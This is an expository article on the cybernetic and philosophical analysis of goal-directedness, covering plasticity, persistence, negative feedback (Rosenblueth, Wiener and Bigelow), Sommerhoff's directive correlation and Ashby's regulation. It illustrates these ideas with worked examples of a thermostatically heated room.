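# Goal-directedness as robustness under changed conditions: the cybernetic account of plasticity and persistence

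## What the criterion says and the problem it was meant to solve

Goal-directedness is the property people ascribe to a process when they describe it as aimed at some end. They say, for example, that a salmon swims upstream to reach the stream where it hatched, or that a thermostat switches a heater on to keep a room warm. From the 1940s onwards, some scientists and philosophers tried to define this property without mentioning wishes or intentions. They proposed, roughly, that a system has a goal if it would still reach a certain state from a different starting point or in different surroundings, by changing its behaviour as needed.

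The proposal came out of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's present state and its goal state drives changes that reduce the gap. A "goal state" here is the condition towards which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not anyone intends it. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Christopher Boorse later developed more exact versions of the idea.

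### Why goals in nature looked suspect

The founders of modern philosophy wanted to remove purposes from physics. Descartes thought them useless there, Bacon called the search for them sterile, and Hobbes mocked the scholastics for explaining the fall of stones "as if stones and metals had a desire". In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) collects these criticisms and asks what exactly the critics rejected. He finds two common pictures of how goals operate in nature, neither of which withstands scrutiny.

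If the salmon's arrival at the end of its journey explains its swimming, a later event seems to bring about an earlier one. This is the worry about backward causation. Kodaj, along with the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, argues that an event that never happens cannot cause anything. If goals worked backwards from the future, every goal-directed process would therefore have to succeed, yet many fail. A foetus that dies in an accident at three months was still developing towards an end, though there was no later birth to cause that development. The birth was possible, but merely possible things do not seem able to cause anything.

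The other picture puts the goal in a mind. When a person walks to a shop for milk, the intention comes before the walk, so no backward causation is needed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes this advantage and reports Nagel's complaint that the view doesn't help with organisms too simple to have intentions, subsystems inside organisms, or inanimate systems. A tadpole, for example, turns into a frog without wanting to. One could say that the tadpole literally has a plan, which Kodaj thinks too weird to be what believers in natural goals had in mind, or that it merely resembles a creature with a plan. The weaker claim is true but doesn't explain in what respect the two are alike, which was the original puzzle.

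Some people explained goal-directed behavior by a vital force found only in living matter. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, counts such forces among the posits that seem incompatible with explanations citing only causal and mechanical facts. But the idea had a basis in observation. The psychologist Clark Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, listed the behavior that had led people to assume a special psychic agent: organisms vary their reactions spontaneously, persist despite obstacles, act before an emergency arrives, and apply what they have learned to quite different situations.

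The robustness criterion keeps observations of this kind without assuming a hidden agent. A statement about what a system would do in other conditions can be true because of how its parts are arranged now, so a future goal doesn't have to cause present behavior. The criterion also accounts for failure, since a salmon that a bear catches halfway was still heading home if it would have got past the obstacles salmon usually meet.

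### Plasticity, persistence and the range of conditions

Following Nagel, Okasha sets out two capacities that the account defines using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same goal state from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence is the capacity to stay on course to a goal state by compensating for perturbations, which are changes in the system or its surroundings that would otherwise take it away from that state.

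The marine biologist E. S. Russell gives examples of both in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a 1945 chapter reissued in 2018. A newt that has lost the lens of an eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, which plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. This is plasticity, because the newt reaches the same end by a new route. A dung beetle that has lost its long hind legs shows persistence by continuing to push its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses the middle legs as well, it pushes with the stumps and the end of its abdomen. But if it loses only its forelegs, it is helpless, because no other part of its body can replace their thrust. Every such system has a range of conditions under which it would still reach the goal state, and the loss of the forelegs falls outside the beetle's range.

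"Persistence" here means that a system would change so as to counter a disturbance, not that it lasts a long time. A boulder can stay put for centuries, but it lacks persistence in this sense because nothing in it would change to counter a push. A wound shows persistence only while it is healing.

The goal of a process also differs from the function of a part, which is what the part is for. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, since antlers are not doing anything. With behaviour the two ideas often coincide. Saying that attracting mates is the function of a bird's dance seems practically the same as saying that it is the dance's goal. But the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal and function of a behaviour can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with artificial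 lamps show that the plankton move so as to keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took that to be the goal. He said the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

Okasha corrects the biology (the benefit is more likely escape from predators) but accepts the main point, that a behaviour's function may be something that merely accompanies its goal. He is less convinced when the supposed function is a later effect of reaching the goal. Reaching the goal is then itself beneficial, because it leads to the benefit, and could equally be called the function.

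### Behavioural marks of purpose before the cyberneticians

The idea of inferring purpose from behaviour predates 1943. Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), attacked the view that a process has a purpose whenever it tends towards some notable later state. A moving body that slows to a stop was not moving for the sake of rest any more than for the sake of the slow speeds just before it, even though rest strikes an observer as special. By the same reasoning, the universe does not have the dispersal of its energy as its purpose.

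Perry then distinguished a tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to maintain it. A body at rest would have the second only if an extra mechanism restored it to rest after each disturbance, and the proof would be that the mechanism's action regularly varied to match the size of the disturbance. A candle flame fails this test because it regains its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped, not because the flame counteracted it. A house with a furnace and a thermostat passes, provided the heating can cope with the usual changes in temperature. Perry summed up the pattern as E + R = C, where the environment's action E and the response R vary while their combined result C stays constant.

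He doubted whether this was yet purpose. Given the rule, the response follows from the stimulus, and saying that it happens *because of* the constant result adds nothing. He therefore preferred to keep the word "purpose" for adjustments that the organism can modify. He called these adjustments "plastic", using the term differently from the definition above. In later work, as Nahas recounts, he tied purpose to learning, where an animal selects an act because it suits an end.

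Edward Tolman, in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), thought Perry had required too much. His main example was a hungry kitten that the psychologist Edward Thorndike had shut in a box with food outside. The kitten squeezes, bites and claws more or less at random until some movement trips the latch. It then goes out and eats, which ends the hunger that started the struggle. For Tolman, varied acts that continue until one of them removes the condition that set them off were enough for purpose, even if the kitten never got any quicker on later trials. He added that the sequence could be predicted deterministically. A kitten that gives up from exhaustion, or that takes fright and hides when the door opens, has not fulfilled its purpose. Tolman later included learning in his definition. According to Francis Irwin's review, Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) defines purpose by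 persistence together with docility, or teachableness, and finds both even in the single-celled *Paramecium*.

Nahas groups Perry and Tolman with the psychologist Edwin Holt as "purposive behaviourists", who treated purpose as a feature of what the whole animal does in its surroundings. Holt imagined a swimming creature with one light-sensitive spot wired to a fin on the opposite side. This creature can only turn, but adding a second spot and fin, wired the other way, makes it steer towards the light, and its behaviour then refers to something outside it. Perry saw a difficulty in tying purpose to outside objects, since a person can hunt for a pin that isn't there. It is uncertain how much of this work reached the cyberneticians. Wiener attended seminars by Perry and Holt at Harvard, but Nahas calls the evidence of influence limited and circumstantial, and Wiener complained in 1942 that no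 behaviourist had really understood the possibilities of behaviour.

Reaching one end by many routes is not enough to show purpose. The psychologist Albert Weiss, whom Hull quotes, pointed out that a raindrop may fall from leaf to leaf, soak into the soil or run down a brook, and that it nearly always reaches the sea. Weiss meant to show that human purpose is only a more complicated version of the same physics. The example can also serve as a warning against inferring purpose from varied routes alone, because nothing about the drop changes to get it past an obstacle.

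Russell took the point. His 1945 list of the marks of goal-directed activity has five entries:

- action normally stops when the goal is reached;
- it usually continues if the goal is not reached;
- it may vary, with one method replacing or making up for another;
- the same goal may be reached in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end is more constant than the means;
- conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

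He says that active persistence and the use of alternative means are distinctive. Coming to a definite end is not, since a stone rolls to the bottom of a hill and an unstable system may settle into the same equilibrium from several starting points. One of his experimental cases is close to a controlled test. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the normal concentration returns, and an animal given extra blood destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and promptly replaces the blood by transfusion, neither process occurs, because the animal is already in the end state.

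Russell believed that no inorganic system had these features. He attributed them to a striving, usually unconscious, that he refused to explain either by mechanism or by conscious purpose. The cybernetic account differs from his on these points. It keeps the constancy of ends and the variation of means but, like Perry's, allows that a heating system could have both.

### A heated room

Suppose that a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors. It settles at the temperature where the loss equals the heat supplied:

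indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + (heater output in watts ÷ 100)

The room now has a 2,000-watt heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C. To hold 20 °C, the heater must supply an average of 100 × (20 − outdoor temperature) watts. This is 0 watts when it is 20 °C outside and 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C, so the room can stay at 20 °C whenever the outdoor temperature is within that range. At −5 °C, it would need 2,500 watts, more than the heater can supply, so it settles at −5 + 20 = 15 °C. The table compares this room with one whose heater always gives 1,000 watts and one with no heater.

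| Outdoors | Average output with thermostat | Room with thermostat | Room with constant 1,000 W | Unheated room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 2,000 W | 15 °C | 5 °C | −5 °C |
| 0 °C | 2,000 W | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| 5 °C | 1,500 W | 20 °C | 15 °C | 5 °C |
| 10 °C | 1,000 W | 20 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| 15 °C | 500 W | 20 °C | 25 °C | 15 °C |
| 20 °C | 0 W | 20 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

On a steady day at 10 °C, the two heated rooms have the same temperature and use the same amount of heat. A record of that day would show no difference between them, even though they would have behaved differently in other weather.

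Asking only whether a room would return to its usual temperature after starting from a different one does not bring out the difference, because all three rooms would. Suppose an oven warms each room 8 degrees above its usual temperature while the weather stays the same. If each room stores 720,000 joules per degree, the excess in the unheated room shrinks to about 3 degrees after two hours and about 1 degree after four, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The room with the constant heater loses its excess at the same rate. The room with the thermostat returns faster because its heater cuts out. At 10 °C outdoors, it is back at 20 °C after about 70 minutes, when the room with the constant heater is still above 24 °C.

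The two rooms behave differently when the outdoor temperature falls from 10 °C to 5 °C. The room with the constant heater drops to 15 °C and stays there. In the room with the thermostat, the heater gives another 500 watts and the temperature remains at 20 °C. The cold counts as a perturbation because this room would also have dropped to 15 °C if its heater had stuck at 1,000 watts. An open window that doubled the heat loss would also require compensation, and it would narrow the range of conditions in which the room stays at 20 °C, since 2,000 watts would then be enough only down to 10 °C outdoors.

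The comparison with the stuck heater matters as much as the change in the weather. A perfectly insulated room at 20 °C would also stay at 20 °C in any weather, even without a heater, because the cold could not affect it and there would be nothing to compensate for. If that room were warmed by 8 degrees, it would stay at 28 °C instead of returning to 20 °C.

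## Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow: purpose as control by negative feedback

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C because the gap between the actual temperature and 20 °C controls the heater. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that control of this kind makes behaviour teleological, in both animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Engineers already used such feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats, but applying it to organisms and human action was new.

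### What the method leaves out

The 1943 paper begins with a way of studying objects in general. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. The "behaviouristic" method examines the output and its relation to the input, and ignores what the object is made of and how its parts are organised. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted this with "functional" study, which looks at the inner organisation. (Their word has nothing to do with function in the sense of what a part is for.)

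Two objects can therefore behave alike however much they differ inside. A television receiver of the time built its picture by scanning one point after another, while a human eye uses about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. Such differences matter to functional study but not to a comparison of behaviour. Nahas stresses that the comparison covers only how a machine and an organism each relate to their own surroundings, and that the two may be unlike in every other way.

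"Behaviour" here means any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by this definition a motionless object "behaves" whenever things around it move. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already said that the term was too broad to be useful unless subdivided.

### From passive behaviour to prediction

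Their classification is a series of divisions. Each row of the table after the first divides only the class in the middle column of the row above.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active: a torpedo under power | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, or "random": a clock |
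| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine that steers towards a moving light | Non-feedback: a snake's strike |
| Does the behaviour anticipate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

An active object may use energy it stored earlier, as long as the present input doesn't power the output directly. A soaring bird counts as passive because the energy it uses stays in the air around it. Since only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme, it has the awkward result that a bird steering a long glide to its nest can't be acting purposefully.

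Predictive behaviour can be of different orders. A cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be makes a first-order prediction, because it extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow or sling is of a higher order. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because smell gives it information only about space, and prediction also needs information about time. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed, without giving experimental evidence, that a rat or dog cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

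They also admitted that the divisions were arbitrary and rested on different kinds of criteria. One could just as well sort behaviour by whether output is proportional to input. They preferred their scheme partly because it drew attention to purpose, a concept then in disrepute.

### A definition that depends on interpretation

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, that would be contact with a ship.

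Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew that "may be interpreted" sounded weak and defended the concept by appeal to human action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, and the muscle contractions follow automatically without being chosen. They argued that purpose in voluntary action is therefore a physiological fact, and that physiologists who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to explain such action because the stimulation activated the output pathways but not a purpose. This defence fits badly with their method, because the purpose a person selects before moving is neither a change in the surroundings nor an outside event. The argument may show that people have purposes, but it gives an observer no way to recognise one in a torpedo.

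Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used examples to argue that only some machines are purposeful, against the view that all of them are. A roulette wheel is not purposeful, because its makers design it to favour no outcome. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but it moves towards no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but its owner can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to the gun. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

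Unlike a bullet, the torpedo turns if the ship turns, but the definition leaves this difference out. Without it, nearly any ending could pass for a goal. The Hungarian philosopher Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, considers a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a definite final position, but that position doesn't help us understand how the clock ran before. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because they found it useful, and looked to feedback for precision.

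### Signals from the goal

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, part of a machine's output energy returns as input, as in an amplifier where it adds to the original signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which an object's margin of error relative to a goal controls its behaviour. Signals from the goal restrict outputs "which would otherwise go beyond the goal". This counterfactual brings the account close to persistence, because the behaviour changes to compensate for error. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not ask how wide a range of conditions the compensation must cover.

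Correction can also cause failure. Suppose a machine is pointing 10 degrees to one side of its target and at each step turns back by a fixed multiple of its error:

new error = (1 − multiple) × old error

With a multiple of 0.5, the error shrinks steadily from 10 to 5 to 2.5 degrees. With 1.5, the error goes to −5, then 2.5, so the machine overshoots but settles down. With 2.5, the error goes to −15, then 22.5, then −33.75, and the machine swings more widely each time.

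Rosenblueth and colleagues described growing swings like these in a machine following a light, and compared them to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when the patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more as it approaches, and the water spills. Wiener (1948) calls this condition purpose tremor in *Cybernetics*. Rosenblueth and colleagues (1943) suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The tremor is a strong point in favour of the feedback account, which predicts a particular way of failing as well as success. But it also complicates the account, because the patient is still trying to drink while the control that is supposed to constitute the purpose is breaking down.

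"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is inconsistent about behaviour without feedback. The paper divides purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback classes, then says, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." Its main example of the non-feedback class is a snake striking at a frog, a movement so fast that nerve impulses could hardly travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter it.

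Nahas thinks the meaning of "feedback" shifts here. On his reading, a signal from the goal need only start purposeful behaviour, whereas it continuously adjusts teleological behaviour. The text gives him some support, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow justify their general claim by saying that signals are necessary "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But they said that by "feedback" they meant control by a margin of error, and a signal that only starts a movement doesn't provide that. The reading also fails for their other example, a machine that can't detect light but is set to hit a luminous object. The person who aims the machine sees the light, but the machine receives no signal from it, so it is hard to say how the machine differs from the gun.

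Plasticity and persistence describe these cases better. The snake's aim is plastic, because the snake would have struck further to the left if the frog had been sitting there. But the strike lacks persistence, because the snake misses if the frog jumps after the strike has begun. The light-insensitive machine has neither capacity unless one counts the person who aims it as part of the system.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hoped that their definition would also remove the old worry about backward causation. They held that purposefulness, as they defined it, was "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and that a teleological system could be fully deterministic. Nahas finds the claim of independence from causality odd and considers three readings of it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow may have had circular causation in mind, or meant that purpose describes behaviour without explaining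 it, or thought that causal questions belong to functional study and purpose to the study of behaviour. Nahas prefers the third reading because the paper's closing lines draw the same contrast between behaviour and "functional relationships".

Later writers have often adopted the circular reading. For example, *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, credits the 1943 paper with explaining purpose by present causes that have present effects, acting in a circle. This describes a thermostat well but doesn't cover the snake's strike, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called purposeful even though no feedback loop operates during it.

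### The exchange with Taylor

Besides the definition of behaviour, Taylor objected to the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had used once and never defined. He took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation, which excludes very little, since everything is related in time and place to something else. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

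Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, without Bigelow. They complained that Taylor had rejected almost everything in their paper but offered no account of purpose himself. Their main example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, was a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced its human driver, and evidently thought it would make none.

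Rózsahegyi reports that the rule behind the example is that an observer should recognise purpose from the nature of the act, without examining or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. The designer's intentions were irrelevant for the same reason. If a torpedo homes in on sound, its goal is the source of the sound, whatever its makers wanted, and a light-sensitive machine's goal may be to find light or to avoid it.

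In his rejoinder, as Rózsahegyi recounts it, Taylor used the car example against them, arguing that the behaviour did not make the purpose clear. A driver who closes in on a pedestrian, and even hits him, may have meant to run him down or only to frighten him. Or the brakes may have failed, in which case hitting him was no one's purpose. Taylor concluded that purpose requires a desire for some future state and a belief about it, both prior to the behaviour. He allowed both to be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it.

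His objection is sound if we consider only a single drive, but it has less force if we can also ask what the car would have done in other conditions. If the car would have turned to follow the man up some steps, failed brakes are a poor explanation. If it would have stopped short of him had he tripped, the driver probably only wanted to scare him. The 1943 definition doesn't call for such comparisons, though the idea of feedback suggests them. It is harder to say whether they could ever narrow the possibilities to one goal.

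Taylor's own account works well for people, including an alchemist who seeks the philosopher's stone, which doesn't exist and so can't send him signals. But it is hard to see what a tadpole's tacit belief about becoming a frog would be. Rózsahegyi thinks that Taylor was right about conscious human action but contrasted it with the cybernetic concept without examining that concept. She also faults Rosenblueth and Wiener for turning a special principle of machine design into a general rule for recognising purpose. Taylor also remarked that their thesis was hardly new, since Perry had discussed a virtually identical one more than thirty years earlier.

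According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener also made a concession in their reply by revising their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. The 1943 classification had allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful. A compass needle has no energy supply of its own, so the source of the energy no longer helped to separate things with goals from things without them. This was a small loss, because the ordinary roulette wheel, their original example of a purposeless machine, also gets its energy from the hand that spins it, and the bird gliding to its nest could now qualify as purposeful.

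The compass needle was a more serious problem for the claim that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. If something pushes the needle away from north, a magnetic force turns it back. This turning force is proportional to the sine of the angle between the needle and north, so it is zero at north and greatest at 90 degrees. This could be called control by a margin of error, but so could a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl, and the definition of negative feedback would then include ordinary equilibrium systems. If the needle's return is not negative feedback, the needle is purposeful without it, which contradicts the claim.

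Rosenblueth and Wiener could still reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under feedback control. "Purposeful" would then mean little more than that an observer can name a state in which the behaviour ends. Perry's test was stricter because it required an extra mechanism to restore the equilibrium, which a compass needle lacks.

### Can an observer detect feedback from outside?

Restricting "teleological" to systems with feedback helps only if an observer can tell when feedback is present, and feedback seems to be internal to a system. Rózsahegyi describes a ship's steering gear in which one voltage represents the rudder's intended position and another its actual position. A comparing unit subtracts one from the other, and the amplified difference drives a motor that turns the rudder until the difference is zero. She identifies the machine's inner goal with the reference signal, a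 part of the structure that represents the final state in advance and that someone watching the ship's course would not see.

Nahas nevertheless holds that the 1943 definition of feedback refers only to inputs and outputs. Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in 1945 that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input, which is a good reason to ignore whether a loop consists of nerves or wires. But this also creates a problem, because one of those structures might have no loop. And when Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that the snake's strike lacks feedback, they cited the time nerve impulses take, which is a fact about the snake's internal workings.

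The critics mostly overlooked this difficulty. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor and the philosopher Israel Scheffler had mainly criticized the behaviouristic assumptions and the choice of the word "teleological". Both sides had accepted the concept of feedback itself more or less on intuition.

The heated room shows why intuition isn't enough. Suppose an engineer replaces the thermostat with a thermometer on the outside wall and a controller that sets the heater to 100 × (20 − outdoor temperature) watts, which is exactly what the room loses at 20 °C. Nothing measures the indoor temperature, so there is no error signal. Yet if the room starts at 20 °C, it stays there at any outdoor temperature between 0 and 20 °C. When the outdoor temperature falls from 10 °C to 5 °C, the heater gives another 500 watts, just as it did under the thermostat.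 Engineers call this feedforward.

A different disturbance distinguishes the two systems. If someone opens a window when it is 10 °C outdoors, the heat loss doubles to 200 watts per degree. The thermostat raises the heater's output to 2,000 watts and the room stays at 20 °C. The outdoor controller still supplies 1,000 watts, so the room cools to 10 + (1,000 ÷ 200) = 15 °C. An observer can therefore get evidence of feedback by choosing a suitable disturbance, without looking inside the system.

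The evidence is never conclusive, because the engineer could add a sensor to the window and program the right correction for that too. Each added sensor deals only with the disturbance it was built for, whereas the thermostat responds to a change in the room's temperature whatever the cause, within the limits of the heater. But the outdoor controller already keeps the room's temperature constant as the weather changes, by varying the heat output. This system therefore has a goal if goals are defined by robustness, but not if they are defined by negative feedback.

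## Sommerhoff: a response matched to circumstances so that the outcome stays the same

Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, offered a criterion that the room with the outdoor controller can satisfy. It requires a relation between what a system does and its circumstances, which he called directive correlation, but doesn't require feedback or any other particular mechanism to produce that relation. According to Nagel, whom Okasha quotes, Sommerhoff wanted an account that would apply to the goals of people, living things incapable of intentions and inanimate systems.

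### The definition

Directive correlation involves four things at three successive times, t₀, t₁ and t₂:

- the coenetic variable (CV), an earlier state of affairs at t₀ that influences both the response and the circumstances (the name comes from the Greek for "common");
- the response (R), which the system makes at t₁;
- the environmental circumstance (E), also at t₁;
- the focal condition (G), the goal state that follows at t₂.

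A response R is directively correlated with a circumstance E, with respect to an outcome G, if the coenetic variable CV has a set of possible values, including its actual one, that meets two conditions. First, changing CV from one value in the set to another changes both R and E. Second, a response and a circumstance lead to G if they result from the same value of CV, but not if they result from different values.

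In symbols, suppose that CV could have been c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, and that each value cᵢ would have produced the response rᵢ and the circumstance eᵢ. Then:

rᵢ together with eⱼ leads to G if and only if i = j

The "if" means that the system would have reached G in each alternative case, and the "only if" means that it would have done so because the response fitted the circumstance. The "only if" also makes each change of circumstance a perturbation, because G would not follow if the circumstance changed from e₁ to e₂ while the response stayed at r₁.

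The definition covers both plasticity and persistence. The correlation amounts to plasticity if CV is the system's starting point, and to persistence if CV is something that disturbs the system later.

### Three rooms

In the heated room, G is an indoor temperature of 20 °C, E is the outdoor temperature and R is the heater's output. CV is the weather slightly earlier, which affects both the outdoor thermometer's reading and the outdoor temperature afterwards. The table gives the temperature the room would settle at for each combination of three circumstances and three responses.

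| Outdoors | Heater at 500 W | Heater at 1,000 W | Heater at 1,500 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | **20 °C** | 25 °C | 30 °C |
| 10 °C | 15 °C | **20 °C** | 25 °C |
| 5 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C | **20 °C** |

The outdoor controller runs the heater at 500 watts when it is 15 °C outside, 1,000 at 10 °C and 1,500 at 5 °C. These three pairings keep the room at 20 °C, and the other six leave it too hot or too cold. The heater's output is therefore directively correlated with the outdoor temperature, with respect to the goal of 20 °C indoors.

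Now suppose the heater's warm air escapes up a chimney and the neighbours keep every adjoining room at 20 °C, so this room stays at 20 °C too. The controller still raises the output when the weather turns cold, so R and E still vary together. But all nine cells of the table would now read 20 °C, including those for mismatched pairs. There is no directive correlation, because the outcome occurs whatever the heater does.

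A heater stuck at 1,000 watts also fails, for a different reason. When it is 10 °C outdoors, its response fits the circumstance, but different earlier weather would have changed E without changing R.

### Why mismatched pairs must be possible

The definition makes sense only if a response could have occurred in the wrong circumstance. Sommerhoff therefore required the variables to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone must not tie a given value of one to a given value of the other. R and E can meet this requirement and still vary together. In the heated room, they vary together because of a particular piece of equipment, and if someone cut the wire from the outdoor thermometer, any output could occur in any weather.

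Nagel later adopted the requirement under the name "orthogonality". Okasha finds it somewhat obscure but explains that it is meant to exclude processes such as a marble's coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Without it, the marble might count as goal-directed. Suppose a push moves the marble left or right, and call its new position the circumstance and the force on it the response. On either side, the force points back towards the bottom, so the marble returns there. If the force were mismatched to the position and pointed outwards, it would carry the marble away. The marble fails the requirement because such mismatches can't occur, since gravity and the slope of the bowl fix the force at every position.

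To apply this requirement, one must first decide which features of a system to hold fixed while its variables change, and the laws of nature don't determine that on their own. Turning the bowl upside down would make the force point outwards, and although that would alter the system, so does cutting the thermometer's wire.

### Responses that come before the disturbance

An automatically aimed gun, of the sort Wiener and Bigelow had in mind, shows that the definition covers more than feedback. Suppose each shell takes 8 seconds to reach its target. The gun must aim 800 metres ahead of an aircraft that crosses at 100 metres per second, and 640 metres ahead of one that crosses at 80. If it aimed only 640 metres ahead of the faster aircraft, the shell would pass 160 metres behind it. CV is the aircraft's motion when the radar measures it, just before the gun fires. That motion determines both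 the gun's aim and, as long as the pilot holds a steady course, where the aircraft goes. G is the meeting of shell and aircraft. The aim is directively correlated with the aircraft's course, even though nothing corrects the shell after it leaves the barrel.

The snake's strike, which Rosenblueth and colleagues could not easily fit into their scheme, has the same form. The CV is the frog's position just before the strike.

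If the pilot swerves after the gun has fired, the shell misses. On a strict reading, the aim was not directively correlated with the aircraft's course, because the actual aim and course did not lead to G. Yet the gun was plainly aiming at the aircraft. To count the aiming as goal-directed despite the miss, one has to exclude the swerve from the range of conditions and ask what would have happened without it.

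### Ashby's account of regulation

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby reached a similar idea using a game. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a player called D chooses a row of a table, and a player called R, who has seen the choice, chooses a column. R wins if the cell where they meet contains the target letter, *a*. In the simplest table, each of three rows contains *a*, *b* and *c* in a different order, so R can always get *a* by choosing the right column for each row. R could also always get *b*, or always get *c*. Since the table is the same in each case, R's rule for choosing columns is what makes *a* the goal.

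D stands for disturbances, R for a regulator, and the table for the part of the world the regulator must take as given. Ashby matched these terms with Sommerhoff's, though he added that he might be misinterpreting Sommerhoff. In this matching, Sommerhoff's coenetic variable corresponds to the disturbance, the response to R's move, the focal condition to the outcome, and the environmental circumstance to the table.

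The last of these is a loose fit, because a circumstance changes with the coenetic variable, while the table is a fixed rule giving the outcome of every combination. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, separated the circumstances, meaning the events that a disturbance causes in the rest of the system, from the rule by which those events and the regulator's actions produce an outcome. In this version, a regulator is good if the outcome is acceptable for every value of the disturbance. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where the disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's own posture.

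Ashby's notion of regulation is broader than directive correlation. He described a good regulator as a barrier to information. A water-bath, for example, is well regulated if nobody can tell from its temperature record what heat or cold reached it during the day. A tortoise's shell acts as a barrier by being hard, and a fencer without armour does so by watching the opponent and parrying. Ashby thought the two were fundamentally the same, but only the parrying fits Sommerhoff's definition, because the shell does not change when something bites it. Ashby was also willing to call an equilibrium the apparent goal of the system that settles into it.

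One of Ashby's larger tables shows how a regulator can pass from one kind of defence to the other. It has five rows, and a single column contains *a* in four of them. As long as D avoids the fifth row, R can win by playing that column every time, much as the tortoise does. R has to take D's move into account only because of the fifth row. To study cases where R must always do so, he set aside tables in which any column contains the same outcome twice. R may still have several winning moves in one row. Sommerhoff's stricter definition excludes this unless they all count as a single response. Ashby's condition seems better here, since an animal that can reach food equally well by two paths is no less goal-directed for having a choice.

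A goal in this framework can also involve constant movement. Ashby's example is a searchlight following an aircraft. The searchlight swings through wide angles relative to the ground, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

### Acting on causes and acting on errors

Feedback is a special case. When someone lowers a cold flask into a water-bath with a thermostat, the flask (CV) cools the water (E), and the cooling turns up the heater (R). The response still depends on the disturbance, but the information reaches the heater less directly, through the water. Ashby pointed out that the bath can't react to the sight of someone approaching with the flask.

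He also argued that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because it gets its information about disturbances from the outcome it is supposed to hold constant. The better it works, the less information it gets. If the temperature never moved, the heater would have nothing to respond to. This limitation matters little where small errors do no harm, because those errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones.

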